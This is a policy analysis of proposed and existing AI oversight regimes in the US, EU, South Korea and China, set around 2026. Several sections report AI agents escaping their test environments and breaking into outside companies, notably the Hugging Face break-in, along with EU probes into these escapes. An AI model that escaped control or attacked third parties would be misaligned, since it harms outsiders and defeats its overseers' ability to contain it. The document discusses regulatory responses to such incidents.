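Trahan's revision would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. The bill may therefore lose the support of the Republican who helped write it.

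### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. This would reverse the usual American technology policy, because the government would no longer have to prove that a model is dangerous to keep it off the market. Approval would cover ordinary serious risks as well as emergencies. However, a regulator short of staff could delay harmless models too, and CAISI's budget suggests that Congress may not pay for enough staff.

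Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

It is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into developing them, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Together these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

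Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim for damages. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and an emergency power for "serious and immediate danger". Maloy is a Republican from Utah, so this is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties.

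The bill's timing is harder to defend. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, government standards would still not apply until mid-2028. The government needs time to hire evaluators and write the standards, but the sponsors could bring forward the simpler duties, such as incident reporting.

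A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with a Republican two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that inspired it. But the bill's definition misses that break-in, because it covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

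### What would happen to CAISI

The SAFE AI Act would turn CAISI into a regulator with power over how fast companies develop models. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on private testers, so the government would mainly supervise their tests. CAISI could become the technical staff of the new regulator or remain a separate adviser.

The June draft would have given CAISI the power to license auditors and moved it out of NIST, but kept it within the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to stop a profitable product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience with national security research. But Commerce already runs export controls, and moving CAISI out would separate its testers further from the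 officials who have stopped a model.

The least ambitious option is the AI Security and Innovation Act, one of the smaller House bills. It would write CAISI's current duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and require a study of whether it should have more powers. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would probably not protect the next director, at least if the bill follows the June draft. Under that draft, the commerce secretary appoints the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A fixed term for the director, or a duty to publish assessments, would address what happened in 2026 more directly.

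### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. But the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Under the bill, the Commerce Department could not set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

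To stop a model, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, noted that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model on the market (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

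After the June order, Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, since a court would at least have asked for details of the security concern. But a court can protect a company after a short emergency order as well as before one. The FRONTIER Act provides for a fast hearing after the order, at which the government has to justify what it did. Under Anthropic's draft, a model could stay on sale during the court proceedings.

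The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gives no federal body the power to update the standards, so only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim concedes that the draft improves on FRONTIER in some areas, including companies' security, containment failures and automated AI research. Those provisions would be worth keeping, but the draft as a whole would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

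Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stronger outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, and government authority to block unsafe models. It also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The outline is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the October draft, but it is still a blog post, and whether the company has changed its position will depend on the details of the blocking power.

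### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership, which helps to set the agenda. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus.

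That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but probably not to make it law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump has opposed anything that might slow the industry. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want a special committee on AI, while incoming committee leaders are lobbying to keep jurisdiction over it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, which goes well beyond any of the three bills. Technology companies still want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for them, argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small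 businesses.

At a conference in Washington on December 1, Schruers, a Utah lawmaker and a privacy advocate all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law soon. The advocate did not expect a president to sign one within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, is more hopeful. She told the Associated Press that public interest and new state laws give the next Congress "real dealmaking potential".

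A smaller law looks more likely to pass than one creating a full regulator. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Congress could require both, establish CAISI in statute, and leave the power to stop a model for later. That would give the federal government about the same powers California has now.

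Another serious incident could change this quickly. The FRONTIER Act went from draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, and most of the strongest proposals followed the break-ins. Members of Congress who work out the details now will have a text ready and won't have to write one in the week after a disaster.

### A dangerous model a week before release

Suppose CAISI finds, a week before launch, that an American model gives serious help with cyberattacks, but the developer plans to release it anyway. Under present practice, CAISI would know this only if the developer had submitted the model. It could send its findings to the company and the Commerce Department, but it could not order a delay. Since June, it has also been unable to publish warnings.

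The decision would then move to the White House. Officials could call the company and ask it to wait, and it would probably agree, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If it refused, the Commerce Department could send another export control letter the same evening, though whether it did might depend on who had the president's attention that week. The letter would not necessarily stop a release to Americans.

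Under the SAFE AI Act, once all its provisions applied, government evaluators would already have been working inside the company. They should have tested the model before the company's own staff began to use it, so they would probably have found the problem months earlier. The commerce secretary could refuse the release because the model failed a published standard, and the refusal would cover American customers too. If the company released the model anyway, it would face civil penalties, and an emergency order could stop the model.

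During the first 18 months, the secretary would have only the emergency power. A model's serious help with cyberattacks might well count as a serious and immediate danger, but the government would have to find out about it first. Until the evaluators arrived, the government would still depend on the developer to submit the model.

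## The EU AI Office, which was created with powers to inspect and fine

European Union law already includes much of what the three American bills propose. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from the developer of a frontier model, test the model without the developer's consent, restrict its sale and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office does this work. The powers took effect on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

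The British and American institutes began as voluntary testers, and legislators are still debating whether to give them powers. The EU instead set up the AI Office in early 2024 to enforce a law it was about to adopt. CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles* reports that Roberto Viola, who headed the responsible Commission department, said the Office was built to exercise power in practice. He said this could include sanctions or market intervention, which he called "extreme scenarios".

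### Place, staff and technical capacity

The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission rather than as a separate agency, as the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission therefore decides on any fine that the Office's staff prepare, and it has long experience of fining large technology companies under competition law. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and wants European AI companies to grow, so its leaders may have reasons unrelated to safety to hold back. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the Office has enough powers and resources. A review due a year later must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency.

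When it opened, the Office planned to have about 100 staff, 20 of them from Viola's department. In May 2024 the Commission raised the figure to more than 140, including technologists, lawyers, economists and administrators. One unit would work on the safety of the most capable models. Only some of the staff could test a frontier model. Britain's AISI has fewer people, but its main job is testing.

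The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve for two years. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio as a member and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the chair. The Office can hire outside evaluators too, but the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. This could rule out some of the best candidates, because firms that know how to test frontier models often learned by working for the companies that build them.

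### The duties that the Office enforces

The Act covers general-purpose models and adds stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

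Article 53 requires developers of all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, to document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

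A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This threshold is much lower than California's. It is still unclear whether a break-in that does little harm would meet it.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical or hiring products, but left the enforcement articles for general-purpose models unchanged. It also gave the Office new powers over some AI systems, which are finished products as opposed to the models inside them. These powers include on-site inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. The articles on models do not provide for on-site inspections, and they mention periodic penalties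 in passing but never clearly let the Commission impose them.

### The powers, article by article

Article 90 lets the scientific panel send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least half the panel plus one to agree. The European Commission's *Article 90* does not require the Commission to act on an alert, but it gives independent scientists a formal way to ask for an investigation.

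The Commission would normally start with a request for information. It can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. *Article 91* requires the Commission to state the request's purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the developer's answers are not enough to assess compliance, the Office can test the model itself. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert. In both cases, the European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult a board of member state representatives first. The developer must then provide access.

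The access rules are strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may respond to a worrying result by asking the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but a company that does not comply risks a fine. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make that voluntary commitment binding by decision, without a new law.

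The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs evidence of a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one made on first examination) that the developer has broken the Act. A company might challenge this power in court because the Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions on how to conduct evaluations and proceedings for fines.

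Developers also have procedural rights. Article 94 applies the safeguards of EU product law, which give a company at least ten working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases. Before a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can also see the evidence, though some of it only through outside lawyers and experts. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

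| Power | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Article 91 | Disputed for models still under test |
| Test without consent | Article 92 | The Office must consult the board and have one of two grounds |
| Set mandatory standards | Articles 53 and 55, with detail in a code of practice | A company may comply by other adequate means |
| Stop a model | Article 93; interim measures | Applies to the EU market |
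| Punish refusal | Article 101 | The company must have acted intentionally or negligently |

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million and rises with turnover above that, so a company with €20 billion faces a fine of up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it, because Article 101 lacks the lower cap that the Act gives small companies for other breaches.

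These are maximums, and the Commission must take the gravity and duration of the breach into account. But even a tenth of €600 million would far exceed the $3.1 million that Boeing paid. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, an American developer cannot lower its maximum fine by selling little in Europe.

A company that expects to earn several billion euros from a model might accept such a fine and keep selling. The power to restrict sales therefore matters more than the fine when a model is dangerous, as with Boeing's aircraft.

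### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and general. Article 55, for instance, requires testing that reflects the state of the art but does not say which tests a developer should run or how many times. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that fills in much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it with the companies' participation.

Articles 53 and 55 apply to a company whether or not it signs the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it has met its duties until a formal European standard replaces it. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a company that does not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, so it has to explain its own method and persuade the Office that the method is good enough.

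OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed in 2025. Google did too, although its parent company, Alphabet, had called the Code unworkable, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

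Article 101 does not list breaking the Code itself as a punishable act. But a signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way to prove that it has obeyed the Act. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but Meta has made none for it to consider.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that developers of very capable models must use external experts to test them. Article 55 requires testing but does not mention external experts, so this duty seems to depend on the Code. The Office may therefore find it easier to enforce against OpenAI, which signed the Code, than against Meta, which did not.

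Through the Code, the Seoul commitments that its drafters built on can now help to decide whether a company has broken EU law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before its powers took effect, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, although AISI had already tested the model.

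Both companies told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission later judged this voluntary information insufficient. By October 9 it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The questions covered copyright as well as safety. On October 9 the scientific panel also held a special meeting on models that escape their developers' control.

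On November 6 the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

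KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the answers.

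Formal proceedings would be the first step towards a fine, but the Commission can test a model before opening them because the July regulation lets it use its investigative powers at that stage. Its caution so far is therefore partly a choice.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. Some lawyers conclude that the Act cannot cover the summer's break-ins, because the models were being tested.

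According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

The Act's text partly supports this reading. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model that attacks a real company is clearly no longer confined to a simulation. But the phrase fits an accident badly, because the Act uses it for planned trials. A company that tests a high-risk system this way must first submit a plan to a national authority.

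It is also hard to argue that a model's escape puts it on the market. The Act defines putting a model on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes the question as unresolved.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could cite the break-in as evidence that the company failed to assess or control those risks. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may argue something similar, that the company failed to assess risks during internal research.

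The argument works best if the model was already on sale in Europe when the developer tested it. If the model was unreleased, the company can reply that Article 55 did not yet apply. The Commission would then need to show that the company's duties for its existing models also required it to run safe tests, which is plausible, but no court has ruled on it.

In-house use can also bring a model under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model in a company's own system can count as being on the market once the company puts that system into service. Purely internal use is exempt, except for models with systemic risk. A developer that gives such a model to its European staff may therefore have to comply before selling it to anyone. Use confined to offices in California would probably remain outside the Act, because a system counts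 as in service only if the company supplies or uses it in the EU.

A court will probably have to settle at least part of this. The Commission's interpretation matters because the Commission decides which cases to bring, but the Court of Justice makes the final ruling. The EU could also amend the exemption to exclude tests that harm outsiders, which would be cleaner than relying on a generous reading of it.

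### Whether legal power has brought results

The Commission's results so far are modest. It has obtained answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and could fine them if those answers are false or incomplete. But four months after its powers took effect, it had not opened formal proceedings over the break-ins. AISI has no legal powers, yet in the same period it tested several new models and warned the prime minister about one of them.

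This comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which as a regulator has to build cases that hold up in court. The Office also had no powers in May, when AISI had access to Mythos and the Commission did not. That episode mostly shows the value of expert staff whom companies already trust, and the AI Act cannot produce a test like AISI's Zero Energy on demand.

It is also unclear how much the law influenced the companies' decision to cooperate. Both briefed the Commission before August 2, when they could still have refused without risking a fine, but they knew the Commission would soon be able to fine them for refusing.

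The Act is taking effect slowly compared with the pace of AI development. The EU adopted it in June 2024 but delayed fines for model developers by two years. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A formal case could easily outlast the commercial life of the model that prompted it.

Political pressure has had mixed effects. In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. A spokesperson replied that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause". The EU kept to the schedule for general-purpose models, but a year later the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a case against two leading American developers could also affect trade relations.

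A company can also keep a model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing models from the EU, citing the bloc's unpredictable regulation. Most developers want European customers, so a general boycott is unlikely. The danger is greater for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic first gave only to selected partners. If none of those partners is in the EU, the Office may have no right to test the model, and European companies cannot use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

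The US government could cause the same problem. If the Commission had demanded the weights of Mythos 5 while the June export order applied, Anthropic would have had to choose between an EU fine and US criminal penalties.

The Office's powers are still worth having. The Commission could fine a company that refused access to a model on sale in the EU, which Britain could not do in September. But the powers will be more useful once the Office has enough testers to use them.

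### A dangerous model a week before release

Suppose the AI Office finds, a week before launch, that a model gives serious help with cyberattacks, but the developer still plans to release it. The Office should at least know that the model exists, because the developer had to report that its training would pass the threshold. To know how dangerous the model is, the Office would need access to it or the developer's test results, and the developer might argue that it doesn't have to provide either before release.

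Once it had evidence, the Office could ask the developer to wait or add safeguards, and the Commission could make the developer's promise to do so binding. If the developer refused, the Commission could order it to keep the model off the EU market. The Commission would have to show urgency and a likely breach of the Act. A plan to release such a model without adequate safeguards looks like a breach of the duty to reduce systemic risks.

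The developer could argue that it cannot break a duty that begins only at release. The Commission might then have to wait until launch day to issue the order. A delay of a few hours may be tolerable if the model runs on the company's own servers. But if the company published the weights, anyone could copy them in that time, and a recall would achieve little.

The order would not stop sales in the United States or Asia, and criminals there could still use the model to attack a European hospital. Losing the EU market might persuade the developer to postpone the launch everywhere, but the Commission could not require that. The Commission has not yet used the interim power against a frontier model, so it may find out only in an emergency whether it can prepare an order within a week.

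## South Korea and China, where ministries hold the powers

South Korea and China separate AI testing from enforcement, whereas the EU put both in the same office. Both countries have binding AI rules and a body they present abroad as their AI safety institute, but a separate ministry or agency enforces the rules. In South Korea this is the Ministry of Science and ICT. In China it is mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content.

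### The Korean institute's place in the law

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a state-funded electronics research institute. A month later its parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 12 gives the institute a statutory basis, which its British and American counterparts still lack. According to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the article puts the institute under the science ministry and makes it responsible for analyzing risks, developing standards and technology for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries.

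None of these tasks includes giving orders to a company. ITIF, a Washington think tank that is usually wary of regulation, proposed amending Article 12 so that the institute could test models after their release and publish the results. In exchange, parliament would stop using computing power to decide which models are subject to safety duties, because ITIF considers it a poor predictor of risk. That criticism is fair because newer models often match older ones that took far more computing to train. But testing after release would come too late for a model whose weights anyone can download.

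### What a large developer must do

Article 32 contains the Act's safety duties for the most capable models. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that these duties apply only if a model passed a computing threshold in training, uses cutting-edge technology, and is risky enough to significantly affect people's safety or fundamental rights. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the American FRONTIER Act.

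The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and set up a system for managing them. It must then send the results to the science minister, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. But the company does the assessment itself, and the Act does not require the institute to test the model or the ministry to approve it before release.

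Foreign developers have the same duties. Those without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they had revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, earned at least 10 billion won from AI services, or average more than a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the safety results to the minister. This gives the ministry a contact in the country, which matters because most frontier models come from abroad.

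The safety duties may not apply to anyone yet. Two days before the Act took effect, the ministry told reporters that no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Outside estimates had already put xAI's Grok 3 above the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2025, so the ministry was probably relying on the other two conditions, which are vague enough for it to decide either way. The government also called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first, although the EU's had applied since August 2025.

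The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which companies use in fields such as health care, nuclear safety, hiring and lending. Companies must decide for themselves whether their product counts as high-impact, and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. The ministry had received only about ten such requests by September 2026, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). It is rewriting its guidelines and hopes to finish them in January.

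### Who investigates, and a fine of $20,300

The science minister can investigate after learning of a possible violation or receiving a complaint. If the investigation confirms a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. On paper, such an order could stop a model whose developer had ignored its safety duties.

The fine for disobeying an order is at most 30 million won, or about $20,300. Boeing's fine was about 150 times as large. A developer that breaks Article 32 is fined only if it ignores the resulting order. Cooley (2026), an American law firm, also lists refusing a government inspection as a finable offence, but DLA Piper does not. A frontier developer could cover the Korean maximum with a few minutes' revenue, so its main reasons to obey would be to avoid embarrassment and stay on good terms with the government.

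The ministry is not yet using even these powers. It announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The period ends in January 2027 at the earliest, and officials have said they may extend it. The ministry does not appear to have announced any investigation, order or fine under the Act.

Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Act in the six weeks to August 3, 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would go further than the Act by letting the government designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. This would fill the most obvious gap in the Act, because the government could act on the danger itself without waiting for a company to break a rule.

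The government is more cautious. In November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided to clarify companies' existing duties before adding new ones. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the committee promised to legislate quickly if misuse of AI threatened people's lives or rights in ways that existing law could not handle. The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

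The Act needs to clarify what it means to "provide" AI. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that the Act does not apply because it provides customers with loans, not AI. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang did not endorse this reading but wanted the law to rule it out. A frontier developer could make the same argument about a model that only its own staff use, so South Korea may have the same gap for in-house models as the EU.

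### China's registration system

China requires advance approval, which the MONITOR Act would introduce in the United States. Its main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the CAC. In practice, this requirement covers almost any chatbot for the general public.

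The company first tests its own model and documents its training data and safeguards. It sends the file to the CAC's provincial office, where officials can test the model with their own questions, and the national office then decides whether to register the model. A company that builds an app on a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the number has certainly grown since.

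After registration, the CAC and other agencies can inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. They can order corrections and suspend a service that does not comply. They can have a foreign service blocked in mainland China if it breaks the rules. The European Commission has similar legal powers, but Chinese officials have used theirs routinely since 2023.

| Power | South Korea's science ministry | China's CAC |
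|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, including safety results from the largest developers | Yes, at registration and in later inspections |
| Test without consent | No clear right to test a model | In effect yes, since a public service needs registration |
| Set mandatory standards | Yes, but without limits on dangerous capabilities | Yes, mainly for content |
| Stop a model | Can order a company to stop a violation | Can refuse registration or suspend a service |
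| Punish refusal | Fine of up to 30 million won | Suspension, and penalties under other laws |

### Control of content and control of capabilities

The Chinese system mainly controls what a model tells the public. A technical standard from February 2024 describes how a company is supposed to test this. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy, and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

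This standard is more precise than anything the summits or the network have produced. It sets a minimum number of questions and a pass mark, so a company can tell whether it has complied. But it is the wrong test for most of the dangers that ministers discussed in Seoul. A tester who only reads answers to questions would miss most of what AISI's simulated cyberattacks measure.

The two kinds of control do overlap. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent fails a content test as well as a safety test, and rules on training data could remove some dangerous knowledge. Under the 2024 standard, developers should also pay attention to longer-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. A voluntary framework that China revised in September 2025 covers the loss of human control. But neither text requires developers to measure these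 abilities or sets a level of danger at which they must hold a model back.

The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the mainland public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it in-house without registering it. The Chinese state could still intervene under its cybersecurity and criminal laws, and resisting would be risky for the company. But officials would not necessarily learn about the model through the registration system.

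### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The closest Chinese counterpart to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that existing organizations launched in February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit. Its Chinese name translates as "research network", which describes it better than the English one. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Two members, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a Tsinghua institute for AI governance, arranged the network's event at the summit, according to Tsinghua University's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

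The Chinese association's main purpose so far seems to be to represent China in discussions with foreign experts. The international network left China out when it was founded, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way for China to take part in international discussions. The association lets foreign institutes talk to a Chinese organization without dealing directly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

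The association has no regulatory power and cannot require a Chinese developer to hand over a model. The CAC and the ministries have no duty to follow its advice. Its members include some of the country's best researchers on frontier risks, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the association faces obstacles in turning their ambition into influence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, mention domestic challenges and growing geopolitical tensions.

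The association could still matter if its members persuaded the CAC to add tests for dangerous capabilities to the registration system. The agency already has the legal power to require such tests before a service opens, so China could do this without new legislation or a treaty, provided officials cared about cyberattacks and biological weapons as much as they care about political speech.

### China's world AI organization

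China has publicly supported international AI governance since the first summit. In 2023 it backed talks within the UN on creating an international institution for AI, and in July 2025 it called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) treats such statements as encouraging. They are somewhat encouraging, but China's record at the summits is uneven. It endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts but not the ministers' statement in Seoul, which was the most specific about danger.

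At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and urged delegates, many of them from developing countries, to join China in writing more inclusive rules, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

A year later, on July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed China's agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization at a ceremony in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 31. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the July 16 ceremony,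 although Caixin Global (2026) notes that the organization is outside the UN system.

The organization already has a firmer legal basis than the summit series. It is an intergovernmental body founded on a treaty and headquartered in Shanghai, so it does not have to start over with each new host.

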